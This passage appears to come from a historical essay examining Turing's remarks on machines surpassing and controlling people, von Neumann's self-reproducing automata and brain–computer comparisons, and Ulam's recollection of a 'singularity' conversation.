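Neither passage was entirely new in 1951. In his 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, Turing listed five objections to the idea of intelligent machines. The first was an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have any rivals in intellectual power. He wrote that intellectual people felt this as much as others did and had more to lose, and that everyone who admitted the possibility agreed it would be very disagreeable. He added that they would find it almost as disagreeable if another animal species superseded us, which was indisputably possible in theory.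 The pigs and rats in the May talk developed from this serious remark in a technical report.

The second objection was a religious belief that any attempt to build such machines was "a sort of Promethean irreverence", like the theft of fire from the gods. Turing called both objections "purely emotional" and thought they did not really need an answer, though he expected that actually building the machines would have some effect on people who objected.

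A public dispute followed. On 9 June 1949, Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon and Turing's colleague at Manchester University, gave the Lister Oration, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", at the Royal College of Surgeons. He argued that no machine could equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt. He also warned that the idea of people thinking like machines lent itself to political dogmas "inimical to man's happiness" and eroded the religious beliefs that supported social conduct.

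The Times reported the speech, and the next day it printed a reply from Turing. He called the existing machine "only a foretaste of what is to come", and said he saw no reason why it should not enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He did not exclude even sonnets, though he thought the comparison a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine.

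Some readers were alarmed. Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, wrote to The Times to urge "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme, and brought up the Erewhonians' precautions against hostile machines. Max Newman, who had brought Turing to Manchester, tried to calm the alarm. In the British Medical Journal he wrote that the first question was whether machines could imitate anything that deserved to be called thought, not whether they could imitate every kind of thought.

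Turing did not retreat to this milder position. A year after his funny newspaper remark, he published a serious argument for the claim behind it. In that 1950 paper he imagined a machine defending its own sonnet in an oral examination, and asked what Jefferson would say if its answers were satisfactory and sustained. Jefferson had dismissed the artificial signalling of emotion as "an easy contrivance". Turing took that to mean something like a machine playing a recording of someone reading a sonnet, and did not think Jefferson would say it of a machine that could discuss its choice of words. If Jefferson still insisted that nobody could know whether the machine felt anything, Turing argued, he would have to say the same of other people.

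In the 1950 paper, Turing also described what he called the "heads in the sand" objection, that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. He attributed it to a wish to believe that people are superior to the rest of creation. If they were necessarily superior, they would be in no danger of losing their commanding position. He thought the wish was likely to be strong in intellectual people, who value thinking more than others do and base their belief in human superiority on it.

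The objection is a bad argument, since a dreadful prospect can still come about. But Turing was attacking only the step from "dreadful" to "impossible", and did not say that the consequences would be harmless. In 1948 he had also dismissed as merely emotional the objection that people ought not to build the machines because it would be irreverent. In 1950 he answered that the builders would no more be usurping God's power to create souls than parents do by having children. That may satisfy someone worried about impiety, but it doesn't address whether the machines would be dangerous.

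### Was he joking?

People have doubted that Turing was entirely serious almost since he made the remarks. When the British Medical Journal printed Jefferson's oration, its editorial said that Turing had probably not meant the sonnet remark "to be taken too seriously". In his 2004 edition, Copeland called the vision of the future at the end of the *Heretical Theory* talk "now hackneyed" and added, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff."

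Gonçalves reads Copeland as suggesting that the remarks were childish comedy. This is somewhat unfair, because Copeland says in his next sentence that the images nevertheless reveal Turing's "profound grasp" of what the universal machine could do, at a time when the only computers were minuscule. Copeland seems to be complaining about the imagery, which decades of science fiction had made stale by 2004. He does not argue that Turing was insincere, or explain why Turing had been making the same points since 1948.

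Proudfoot's reading fits Turing's tone better. She sees the 1951 remarks as "gentle mockery" of an existing panic. Newspapers in the mid-1940s had warned that "the controlled monster" might become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". In 1948 William Grey Walter, a pioneer of cybernetics, found "something sinister" about the new machines. On this reading, Turing chose the pig and the rat to deflate such talk. Proudfoot also hears "a serious edge" in his humour, and thinks he seemed almost to welcome a humiliating lesson for the human race.

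Her account depends partly on her view that Butler was ridiculing opponents of the machine age. Butler's own comments on *Erewhon* leave it unclear what he was ridiculing, so Turing's reference to the book is weak evidence that Turing was ridiculing anyone. Mockery also fits poorly with the end of the May talk, where Turing said that speakers on this subject customarily offered "a grain of comfort" by naming some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate. He could offer none, because he believed that no such bounds could be set.

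The other speakers in the series were more reassuring. Ten days before Turing's talk, Douglas Hartree, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge, had told the same radio audience not to jump to the conclusion that a machine was thinking for itself, since it carried out its programmer's instructions blindly. Newman had reservations about this but did not pursue them. According to Jones, the series repeatedly assured listeners that the work was unlikely to lead to "electronic brains", and Turing was the exception. He could easily have offered the same reassurance if he had only wanted to calm a panic.

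People who dealt with Turing at the time mostly took him at his word. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* quotes a BBC staff member named Holme, who wrote before the talks that Turing did no more in his 1950 paper than "declare his faith" in what was practically achievable in the immediate future. Martin Armstrong, who reviewed the May talk in The Listener, did not treat the idea of a thinking machine as a joke. He said it did not frighten him, but he disliked it because he thought it misused words.

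Turing and Braithwaite (1952) took up the question again with Jefferson and Newman in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a discussion that the BBC broadcast that January. In the same month the police brought a case against Turing for sexual relations with a man. A few weeks later he wrote privately to his friend Norman Routledge that Jefferson had been rather disappointing, and that he feared some people might use a syllogism in future: Turing believes machines think, Turing lies with men, therefore machines do not think. The syllogism is also a bitter joke, but he would have had little reason to worry about it if he had not cared whether people accepted his view.

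### Intellectuals as the target

Gonçalves agrees that Turing believed in the machines, and reads the jokes as satire of intellectuals who guard their status. The best evidence is how often Turing made this criticism. In 1947 he predicted that the computer's "masters" would hide behind gibberish to save their jobs. He said in 1948 that intellectual people had more to lose than others, in 1950 that they were especially inclined to put their heads in the sand, and in 1951 that they were afraid for their jobs.

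Turing had particular people in mind when he made these remarks, or at least spoke to an audience that included such people. In November 1946 Charles Darwin, the director of the National Physical Laboratory and a grandson of the naturalist, wrote to The Times that the new machines would "in no way replace thought" but would increase the need for it. Hartree had written something similar a few days before. Turing, who worked for Darwin, made his remark about gibberish only three months later, to an audience of mathematicians. The *Heretical Theory* talk also had a fitting audience, since a panel discussed each guest's presentation, and its regular members included Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi, both Manchester professors.

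This reading explains much that the others leave out, including why Turing discussed academic employment in a talk about machines outstripping mankind. It may also help explain his use of the word "danger". In 1947 he called it "a very real danger" that the masters would obstruct the machines. By 1951 he was using the word for the possibility that machines might supersede people, and listeners who knew him may have wondered how seriously he meant it.

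But not everything Turing said about this was satire. In the May talk he said that people would feel humbled "as a species", and in the other talk he spoke of "our feeble powers", which included his own. Even in 1948 he said that the reluctance to admit a rival was as common among other people as among intellectuals.

Gonçalves also goes further than the texts support. He suggests that Turing's machines, owned and educated by individuals, would help distribute power more evenly. The evidence for this is thin, and includes Newman's recollection that Turing imagined proud owners repeating the funny thing that "my machine" had said that morning. If the machines took control, as Turing said they would, ordinary people would lose power along with the professors. Gonçalves also applies Turing's statement that he was describing "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams" to a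 long list of human abilities that includes kindness and falling in love. In the 1950 paper, the statement follows a much narrower point, that a machine might help to write and improve its own programs.

### Was it a warning?

Some readers take Turing's words as a straightforward warning. Information Age's *Alan Turing’s nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence* quotes the sentence about control alongside the nephew's argument that pulling the plug will not work, because computers now run on distributed networks and a machine that could communicate with others would already have escaped. The article ends Turing's sentence at the word "control", leaving out the reference to *Erewhon*. Without that reference, and without the assumption "for the sake of argument", the sentence sounds much more like a warning.

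The spread of such readings is understandable. In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history, and Turing's sentence looks like an early version of that warning. Proudfoot sees the modern warnings as a repeat of the alarm of the 1940s. Turing did use the words "danger" and "anxiety", and he refused to reassure his listeners. He gave a warning if the word means only telling people about an unwelcome possibility.

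People who warn of a danger usually want others to do something about it, though, and in these talks Turing did not ask anyone to stop, slow down or take precautions. The only means of control he mentioned, in passing, was the power switch. In the May talk, right after saying he could offer no comfort, he advised against putting great effort into giving machines a human shape, because the results would be as unpleasant as artificial flowers. He put attempts to build a thinking machine in a different category.

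This apparent lack of concern has troubled some of his readers. After Turing died, Jefferson wrote to Turing's mother that he was "a sort of scientific Shelley", a reference to the radical poet. In 1983 Turing's biographer, Andrew Hodges, agreed but also saw a Frankenstein in him, with "the proud irresponsibility of pure science". In The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950*, Hodges describes him as "entirely willing to be the revolutionary", a man who happily called himself a heretic.

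Gonçalves rightly objects that Frankenstein abandoned his creature, whereas Turing wanted to bring his machines up like children. This answers the charge of neglect. But Turing cannot have thought that a good education would prevent machines from taking control, because he expected it of the same machines he had just entrusted to a highly competent schoolmaster.

### What he expected and what he hoped for

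Turing's texts suggest he believed fairly firmly that machines could surpass people. He was less sure that they would, and in May he qualified that forecast with "if it comes at all". The evidence that he expected machines to take control is much weaker, consisting of one conditional sentence with no date and no account of how it would happen. He probably meant that sentence, since it follows from what he had argued for years, but he gave the idea far less thought than he gave to how machines could learn.

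Turing clearly welcomed the prospect of machines matching human intelligence. Near the end of the 1950 paper he wrote that "we may hope" machines will eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. Several of his remarks also suggest that he enjoyed the thought of human pride being humbled, especially among professors, and Proudfoot's "almost to welcome" is about as strong a description as the evidence supports. But Turing never said that he wanted machines in control. He spoke of anxiety as something that the prospect "can give us", which does not show that he was very worried himself.

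## What did von Neumann show about machines that build machines as complex as themselves?

Turing relied on a human experimenter to redesign each child machine. John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another as complex as itself. He argued that it could, and showed how such machines could pass changes on to their descendants. His argument was about construction rather than thought, and he was much more cautious than Turing when comparing machines with brains.

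### The puzzle about complication

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena in September 1948, von Neumann described a conflict between a plausible argument and an obvious fact. The argument is that a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it, as well as the equipment to interpret and carry out that description, so the builder seems bound to be more complicated than what it builds. If each machine had nine-tenths as many parts as its builder, a line that began with a machine of a million parts would be down to about 350,000 after ten generations. Yet living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complicated.

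He returned to the puzzle in December 1949, in lectures at the University of Illinois. The lectures form the first part of *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death. Burks worked from a poor transcript of a lost recording, so the wording is not always von Neumann's own.

In these lectures, von Neumann said "complication" meant how involved an object's purposive operations are, rather than how involved the object itself is. He had no way to measure this, but he thought his conclusions would hold even if complication were measured by the crudest standard, the number of parts.

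### Parts floating in a reservoir

To make the question exact, von Neumann imagined a container with an unlimited supply of simple parts floating in it. The machine floats among them, catches parts that bump into it, and joins them together. He thought roughly a dozen kinds of part would be enough.

Burks reconstructed eight of the parts from notes and memories of talks that von Neumann gave to friends in June 1948. Four handle signals. Three of these compute "or", "and" and "and not", like McCulloch and Pitts's cells, and the fourth produces signals. The other parts are a rigid bar, a "muscle" that shrinks to nothing when a signal reaches it, a device that welds parts together, and one that separates them. To join two bars, for example, a muscle contracts and pulls their ends together, the welder fuses them, and the muscle relaxes. Simple tests can identify a part the machine has caught,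 since a signalling part passes on a signal and a bar does not.

The problem changes with the choice of parts. If the parts can do as much as whole organisms, there is nothing left to explain, and if they are single atoms, the problem becomes one of chemistry. Von Neumann knew of no rigorous rule for choosing them, and he admitted that by starting with ready-made parts he had left out half the problem, perhaps the more important half.

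### The construction

Every machine X in this container has a description, φ(X), which one can write as a row of ones and zeros. The row takes the physical form of a chain of bars, with a side bar for each one and none for each zero. Von Neumann then needed three components:

- The constructor, A, builds X from the floating parts when it has φ(X). It extends Turing's universal machine, which produces only marks on a tape.
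- The copier, B, duplicates φ(X) without interpreting it, much as an office machine might read one punched tape and punch another.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on in the right order, attaches a description to the finished machine and cuts it loose.

Suppose A + B + C starts with one copy of φ(X). In the Illinois version, the work goes as follows:

1. B turns the one copy of φ(X) into two.
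2. A builds X and uses up one copy as it does so.
3. C attaches the other copy to X and releases the pair.

The result is X + φ(X) for any X. If X is A + B + C, then the machine A + B + C with φ(A + B + C) attached produces another A + B + C with φ(A + B + C) attached, which is a copy of itself.

In this version the parent has used up its own description and cannot reproduce again, so the line never contains more than one fertile machine. Burks pointed out that if B makes three copies instead of two, the parent can keep one. The number of fertile machines then doubles every round and reaches 1,024 after ten, as long as there are enough parts.

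### Why the machine uses its description twice

The chain of symbols that describes the machine's body cannot also describe itself if each symbol takes at least one symbol to describe. Suppose the body takes a million symbols. A chain of L symbols would then need at least 1,000,000 + L symbols to describe both the body and itself, which is impossible for any finite L. Lengthening the chain doesn't help, because each added symbol needs at least one more to describe it.

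Von Neumann avoided this regress by having the description cover only the machine's body. A follows the description as instructions and builds a new body that has no description. B then copies the description without interpreting it, which gives the new body its own. Both steps are necessary, because a body without a description could not reproduce, and copying the description would not by itself build a machine.

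The following sentence works in a similar way:

Print these words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print these words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Applying the instruction to the words in quotation marks reproduces the whole line. One copy of those words becomes the new instruction, and the other becomes the new material to copy.

Von Neumann argued that his reasoning was not circular, even though the machine contains a description of its own body. The body, he said, exists before anyone writes its description, and attaching the description does not change the body. In Illinois he added that he had defined A, B and C to work for any X, so he was free to choose an X that included them.

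Von Neumann also considered a machine that could examine any object and copy it directly. To reproduce, it would only need to be given a copy of itself. But he thought this machine would be harder to build, because a machine's parts connect in all directions, which makes it difficult to keep track of the ones already listed. A chain is easy to copy because its parts have a single order.

In 1948, five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA, von Neumann compared the description to a gene, and the copier's work to the duplication of genetic material when cells multiply. He said the comparison was inexact because a real gene probably contains only general cues, not a complete description of the organism.

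### How a change is inherited

If F is any other machine and A + B + C is given the description φ(A + B + C + F), the offspring is A + B + C + F with that same description attached. All later generations are the same. Each of these offspring makes an F as well as another machine like itself. Von Neumann compared F to the enzymes that genes cause a cell to produce.

Now suppose one element changes at random. A change in A, B or C will usually stop the machine from reproducing properly. A change in the part of the description that covers A, B or C will usually make the next generation sterile. But if the change is in the part that covers F, the offspring will have a different device, F′, and will carry the altered description, so its own descendants will have F′ too. A change to F itself would not be inherited, because A builds the offspring from the description.

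Von Neumann thought that most random changes would be lethal, as they are in living things. He suggested reserving the term "self-reproducing" for things that can also pass on mutations. This would exclude growing crystals, which reproduce themselves in a naive sense but which nobody counts as self-reproducing.

In this scheme, a machine can build one more complex than itself, at least if complexity is measured by counting parts. Suppose A + B + C has a million parts and F has 50,000. The first machine has a million parts plus a description, and its offspring has 1,050,000 plus an identical description. A critic could object that the description already specified the larger machine, and that the next generation gains nothing further. For complexity to keep rising, the description has to keep changing in ways that add something useful. Von Neumann's construction allows such changes to occur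 and be inherited, but it gives no reason to expect enough of them.

### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so. He said in Illinois that the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each machine producing others of greater complexity and potential. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but said he had no good estimate.

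The steps above show that a self-reproducing machine can exist if the constructor, copier and controller can. But von Neumann did not design a constructor in the lectures. He said that doing so would be laborious but not difficult in principle.

Von Neumann tried to give a full design in a manuscript he began in the autumn of 1952. Ulam had suggested replacing the floating parts with an endless grid of square cells. Every cell contains the same small automaton, which can be in any of 29 states and communicates with its four neighbours. A machine is a pattern of states, and it reproduces by setting up the same pattern elsewhere on the grid.

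Von Neumann worked on this version for about a year and stopped with the tape unit almost finished. Burks found many errors in the manuscript, some requiring considerable redesign, but he judged them all correctable and completed the machine. The detailed proof is therefore partly Burks's work, and it concerns patterns on a grid, where problems of fuel, friction and supply don't arise.

In the manuscript, von Neumann also asked whether machines that build machines can progress from simpler and less efficient types to more complex and efficient ones. He promised definite answers about construction and self-reproduction, but wrote that this question about evolution first had to be formulated more clearly, especially what "efficiency" meant.

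Von Neumann described the threshold only informally. One self-reproducing machine shows that complication need not fall from parent to offspring, but not that every simpler machine must build something simpler still. In the Hixon lecture he said only that complication at its lower levels is "probably degenerative". The position of the threshold also depends on which parts the machines are built from.

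### Complication is not intelligence

A machine can copy itself without being intelligent. The constructor follows instructions, the copier duplicates marks without interpreting them, and the controller operates the other two in a fixed order. None of them learns anything or solves a new problem. Bacteria reproduce although they cannot do arithmetic, and a machine that proves theorems may not be able to build anything.

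Von Neumann's construction works equally well whether F is a calculating machine or a mousetrap, although he defined complication as the capacity to do difficult and involved things, which sounds closer to intelligence.

The constructor also builds only what its description specifies. If someone wrote a description of a machine cleverer than any person, the constructor could build it, and then thousands more. But writing that description would be the hard part, and von Neumann's machine cannot do it. When he called the process explosive, he meant that the machines could become more and more complex, not that they would become more intelligent. His construction still removes one objection to Good's intelligence explosion, because it shows that it is logically possible for a machine to build something more complex than itself.

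### Brains and computers in numbers

Von Neumann compared brains with computers in both sets of lectures and again in his last work, *The Computer & the Brain* (von Neumann, 1958). He wrote it in 1955 and 1956 for a lecture series at Yale, while he was ill with cancer. He did not give the lectures or finish the manuscript, which Yale published after his death.

The figures below are his rough orders of magnitude. ENIAC was a large US Army computer that used vacuum tubes as electronic switches. Transistors were starting to replace the tubes by the time he wrote the book.

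| | Hixon lecture, 1948 | Illinois lecture, 1949 | *The Computer & the Brain*, 1955–56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve cells in the brain | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| Switches in a large computer | 20,000 (ENIAC) | 20,000 (ENIAC) | 10⁴ |
| How many times faster the artificial switch is | 2,000 to 5,000 | 5,000 | 10⁴ to 10⁵ |
| How many times larger it is in volume | 10⁹ | 10⁹ | 10⁸ to 10⁹ |
| How many times more energy it uses | 10⁹ (per second) | 200,000 (per signal) | 10⁸ to 10⁹ (per second) |
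| Computer memory, in binary digits | 700 (ENIAC) | No figure | 10⁵ to 10⁶ |
| Human memory, in binary digits | No figure | Over 10¹⁰, perhaps 10¹⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |

Vacuum tubes were larger than nerve cells because the space in which one electrode controls the current was about a millimetre deep, while the nerve cell membrane that does the same job was, by von Neumann's figures, about a thousandth as thick. A thousandfold difference in length makes a billionfold difference in volume. This difference was largely why ENIAC weighed 30 tons and used 150 kilowatts.

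In 1949 von Neumann estimated that the brain could do about 200 times as much in an hour as the machines, because it had about a million times as many components, though each was about 5,000 times slower. He thought this understated the brain's advantage, because the number of possible relationships between components grows with the square of their number. In the book he compared equal volumes of nerve tissue and artificial components, and found that the nerve tissue could carry out about 10,000 times as many actions in the same time.

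Von Neumann expected the differences in size and speed between nerve cells and computer parts to affect how brains and computers were organised. Nerve cells are small and slow, so a brain does many things at once, while a computer with fewer but faster parts does one thing after another. One method can't always replace the other, because some steps need the results of earlier ones.

These comparisons used the technology of the day. In their foreword to the 2000 edition of von Neumann's book, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote that microchips had since eliminated the size advantage, at least for flat sheets of components. They also put the number of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, at about 10¹⁴, or 10,000 for each nerve cell in von Neumann's estimate. Von Neumann had suggested that one might need to count synapses rather than cells, but he thought this would raise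 the total only by a factor of 10 to 100.

His estimate of human memory is the weakest of the figures. He assumed that each of the 10¹⁰ nerve cells took in 14 binary digits a second for 60 years, or about 2 × 10⁹ seconds, and that the brain never truly forgot any of these digits. The product is 2.8 × 10²⁰ binary digits, which is 280,000 times the larger figure he had mentioned in 1949. In the foreword to the 2012 edition, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil objected that people remember only a tiny fraction of what they experience.

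In 1949 von Neumann also calculated the minimum energy physically required for a single yes-or-no decision. A nerve cell used about 10¹¹ times as much, so components could in principle use far less energy than the brain's. But he treated the gap as a puzzle about nature rather than an opportunity for engineers, and suspected that the brain uses the extra energy for something like reliability.

### Living with errors

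Reliability was another obstacle to building anything like a brain. If each nerve cell fires ten times a second, a brain goes through about 2 × 10²⁰ firings in 60 years. If any single failure could be fatal, the chance of failure per firing could be no more than about one in 2 × 10²⁰, and von Neumann doubted that nerve cells were nearly that reliable. So the brain must be able to keep working despite errors, bypass faulty regions and repair them later if it can. Engineers, by contrast, designed computers to stop at the first error so that someone could find the fault.

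In the discussion after the Hixon lecture, von Neumann showed how to make a computation more reliable by using several machines. Suppose a machine makes one error in 10¹⁰ steps on average, and a problem takes 10¹² steps. The machine will make about 100 errors and be useless. If three such machines compare results after every step and continue with the majority result, they can fail only if two of them err on the same step. The chance of this is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ per step and 3 × 10⁻⁸ over the whole problem, or one in 33 million. The calculation assumes that the machines fail independently, so it doesn't account for faults they share.

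### Could anyone describe what a brain does?

McCulloch and Pitts had proved that any behaviour someone can describe exactly can be produced by a net of idealised nerve cells. Von Neumann thought this refuted the claim that the brain might have some fully described function that no mechanism could perform. But he doubted that anyone could describe everything a brain does in a reasonable number of words.

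Von Neumann gave the example of recognising triangles. A triangle with straight sides is easy to describe, but people also recognise triangles with curved or incomplete sides, and triangles that are only patches of shading. Each case makes the description longer, and its boundaries still seem vague. Triangles are only a tiny part of what people recognise as visually similar. Von Neumann could not say whether a full account would take thousands of volumes, millions, or some quite impractical number. He thought it possible that the simplest description of this ability was the wiring of the visual brain itself.

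When the physiologist Ralph Gerard pressed him on this, von Neumann said someone might describe the outward functions of the nervous system in 10 or 20 years, and then draw a net that performed them all. But he suspected the net would be much larger than a brain, and possibly "too large to fit into the physical universe". The real problem was to find a net that would fit into a skull and run on the body's energy supply.

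This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to write an intelligent program by hand, but less so for Turing's plan of teaching a machine, which von Neumann did not discuss in the lecture. Engineers now train networks to recognise objects from examples, without first having to describe the objects. Von Neumann still seems to have been right about the description, since nobody can reduce what such a network has learned to a short definition.

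In his last book, von Neumann also argued that the brain's logic and mathematics must differ in structure from ours. Nerves signal quantities by how often they fire, which is precise to only two or three decimal places. Computers of the time worked to ten or twelve, because small errors accumulate in a long calculation and later steps magnify them. Since the brain could not match that precision, he inferred that it must use far fewer steps in a row. The retina, for instance, reorganises an image using only three successive synapses. He concluded that the mathematics we consciously use may be a secondary language built on top of the brain's own.

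### Did he predict machines that outthink people?

In the Hixon lecture, the last two Illinois lectures and the half of the book about the brain, von Neumann made no such prediction. He thought that machines could in principle perform any function someone could describe exactly, which lends some support to the idea that they could match people. He did not discuss whether they might do better than the ablest people. In 1949, his example of an important future use for computers was controlling complicated machinery, such as a missile or a plane in flight.

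In 1948 von Neumann also thought it unlikely that engineers could build much more complex machines without an advanced theory of automata and information, which did not yet exist. He called it inconceivable that they could build one as complex as the human nervous system without such a theory. The next year he suggested that engineers might already be near the limits of what they could do without it, but warned that such statements could sound "awfully ridiculous 5 years later". It took longer than five years, but engineers have since built processors with billions of switches, largely without the theory he had in mind.

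In his introduction, von Neumann called the book a set of speculations about how a mathematician might approach the nervous system. But he said his main aim was to bring out his suspicion that studying the brain would change how people understand mathematics and logic. Kurzweil, however, wrote in his foreword that von Neumann prepared the Yale lectures because he was confident that the hardware and software of human intelligence would ultimately be available. Kurzweil also cited a remark about a "singularity" in human history, but that comes from Ulam's recollection of a conversation, not from the book.

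## What did von Neumann mean by a singularity in history?

The only evidence that von Neumann ever talked about a singularity in human history is one sentence by his close friend Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-American mathematician, in an obituary published more than a year after von Neumann's death. The sentence describes a conversation about technology and ways of life, and doesn't mention computers or intelligence. Later writers have turned it into a quotation from von Neumann, and often into a forecast about thinking machines.

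### One sentence in an obituary

Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled that one conversation had centred on the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and on changes in how people live. He wrote that this seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in the form we know. He did not say when the conversation took place, which speaker used the word "singularity", or whether he took part himself, though he presumably did.

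Ulam did not put the sentence in quotation marks. Just before it, on the same page, he reported von Neumann's fear that civilisation might come to value abstract science less, and quoted him as saying that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". On the next page he quoted a joke about modern mathematics. So he marked von Neumann's own words when he thought he remembered them. The position of the sentence also suggests that the conversation was partly about what people would care about in future, not only what they would build.

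The singularity sentence predates the printed obituary and appears on page 8 of an earlier draft. On 30 December 1957 Ulam wrote to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, that he was sending him this "tentative and preliminary first draft". He said he had written it in haste to meet a deadline, and asked what he should leave out or add. Oppenheimer replied on 9 January that he would not change a word. The institute's archive holds the correspondence between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958).

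Ulam did change some words in the draft. For example, he changed "powers of divination" to "powers of intuition" in a passage about a few mathematicians and physicists whom von Neumann admired. He also moved a remark about the mathematicians who had influenced von Neumann. The journal received the article on 8 February 1958, a year to the day after von Neumann died. The singularity sentence was printed exactly as drafted, so Ulam was apparently satisfied with it, but there is no sign that he checked it against any record of the conversation.

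Ulam was in a good position to know what von Neumann thought. In a 1974 conversation with the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota (MacTutor's *Ulam and Rota discuss von Neumann*), he said he didn't think von Neumann had known anybody more intimately than him. But he added that von Neumann "tended to tell people what they wanted to hear", which makes it harder to judge how far any private remark reflected his settled opinion. Ulam's memory could also slip. He told Rota that von Neumann had chaired a missile committee set up after Sputnik, but the satellite was launched eight months after von Neumann died. The obituary is a better source than the interview because Ulam wrote it within a year of von Neumann's death, though the conversation it recalls may have taken place much earlier.

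### Poles and essential singularities

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving smoothly. "Essential singularity" is a term from the study of functions of complex numbers, and both men would have known it well. It does not mean a point where something becomes infinite.

The function 1/z does become infinite at zero. Its value is 10 at z = 0.1 and 100 at z = 0.01, and its size grows without limit as z approaches zero from any direction. Mathematicians call this a pole. It is a fairly tame kind of singularity, because multiplying the function by z gives the constant 1, which has no singularity.

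The function e^(1/z), where e is about 2.718, has an essential singularity at zero. At z = 0.1 its value is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, but at z = −0.1 it is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. If z approaches zero at right angles to these two directions, the value stays the same size but goes round a circle faster and faster. Multiplying the function by a power of z does not remove the singularity. Around 1880 the French mathematician Émile Picard proved that near an essential singularity a function takes every value infinitely often, with at most one exception. For e^(1/z) the exception is 0. The function equals 5, for instance, at a point about 0.154 from zero, at another about 0.0016 from zero, and at infinitely many closer points.

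Many later readers have a third idea in mind, a quantity that grows so fast that it becomes infinite on a particular date. Suppose something doubles in 10 years, then in 5, then in 2.5, and so on. It will double infinitely many times within 20 years. Its size after t years is 20/(20 − t) times the original, or 2 times after 10 years, 4 after 15 and 8 after 17.5. At t = 20 this formula has a pole, not an essential singularity. Ordinary exponential growth has no singularity of either kind at any date. A quantity that doubles every 10 years is 4 times its original size after 20 years and about 1,000 times after a century.

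In 1960 the Austrian-American scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues made a famous forecast in which the world's population became infinite. The Argentine newspaper Ámbito's *Las predicciones apocalípticas tienen valor, incluso cuando se equivocan* recounts that they modelled population growth and calculated that on Friday 13 November 2026 people would be so crowded that they would crush one another to death. No population can be infinite, so a formula like this has to fail before the predicted date. At most it is a warning that the present trend cannot last.

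Taken literally, an essential singularity in history would be a moment near which almost anything might happen. This would fit the rest of Ulam's sentence quite well, since he wrote that human affairs could not continue as we know them, not that progress would become infinite. But the comparison breaks down because the wild behaviour of e^(1/z) appears only when z can approach zero from every side, whereas time runs in one direction along a line. If t is time and the singularity is at t = 0, then e^(1/t) simply shrinks towards zero as the moment approaches.

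The word may also have been Ulam's own. On the next page of the obituary he used another term from the same branch of mathematics, writing that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future "by inducing a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond its original domain. For example, the sum 1 + x + x² + … equals 1/(1 − x) when x is between −1 and 1, but 1/(1 − x) also has a value at x = 2, where the sum grows without limit. Ulam had written "analytic prolongation" in the draft, so he chose this vocabulary himself.

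Nothing in the obituary connects the two images, although they could be combined by saying that a forecaster extends the past into the future, as one extends a function, and cannot get past a singularity. The obituary does contain some evidence that the word was von Neumann's, because Ulam wrote that his friend liked to make ironical comments on historical and social events "with a mathematician's formulation". If this was one of those comments, it may have been partly a joke. "Essential" may also have meant only "fundamental". Von Neumann may never have used the technical term, so an interpretation of his views should not depend on it.

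### "Can We Survive Technology?"

*Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), an essay von Neumann signed, is a much better source for what he thought about accelerating technology. It looks ahead from 1955 to 1980. Fortune magazine published it in June 1955, when he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and introduced him as a man of "constructive pessimism".

Von Neumann argued that technology was heading for a crisis because the earth is finite. The industrial revolution had made large operations faster through cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication. But human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities, so people had mainly used the extra speed to cover larger areas rather than to finish sooner. Businesses, armies and states had grown accordingly. This growth had eased the tensions created by progress, since there was usually more room to expand. Now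 that technology was beginning to affect the whole planet, that room was running out.

The military effects had come first. Von Neumann wrote that by 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to be adequate as military units, and only Russia could suffer a major defeat without collapsing. Nuclear weapons took this trend to its extreme, and he thought existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

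He expected other technologies to add to the strain. Nuclear power might make energy free within a few decades, "just like the unmetered air". He thought climate control would be an even larger change. He wrote that carbon dioxide from industry might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and that the last ice age was only fifteen degrees colder than the present. People could change a region's climate by spreading thin layers of coloured matter over ice to make it absorb more sunlight, at a cost comparable to building a railway system. Measures in the Arctic might alter the weather in temperate countries. He thought climate control would tie each nation's affairs to those of every other more thoroughly than the threat of nuclear war had done, and could lead to forms of climatic warfare nobody had yet imagined.

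Von Neumann rejected a ban on especially dangerous technologies as a "pseudosolution", for several reasons. He thought the sciences were so intertwined that only ending all technological progress would work in the long run. Useful techniques are so close to harmful ones that nobody can keep them apart for long, and even military secrecy lasts perhaps five years. A ban would also reward whoever broke it, so a worldwide authority would have to enforce it, and a world able to create such an authority would already have solved its international problems. Finally, he thought a ban was so contrary to the spirit of the industrial age that people would accept it only after the disasters it was meant to prevent.

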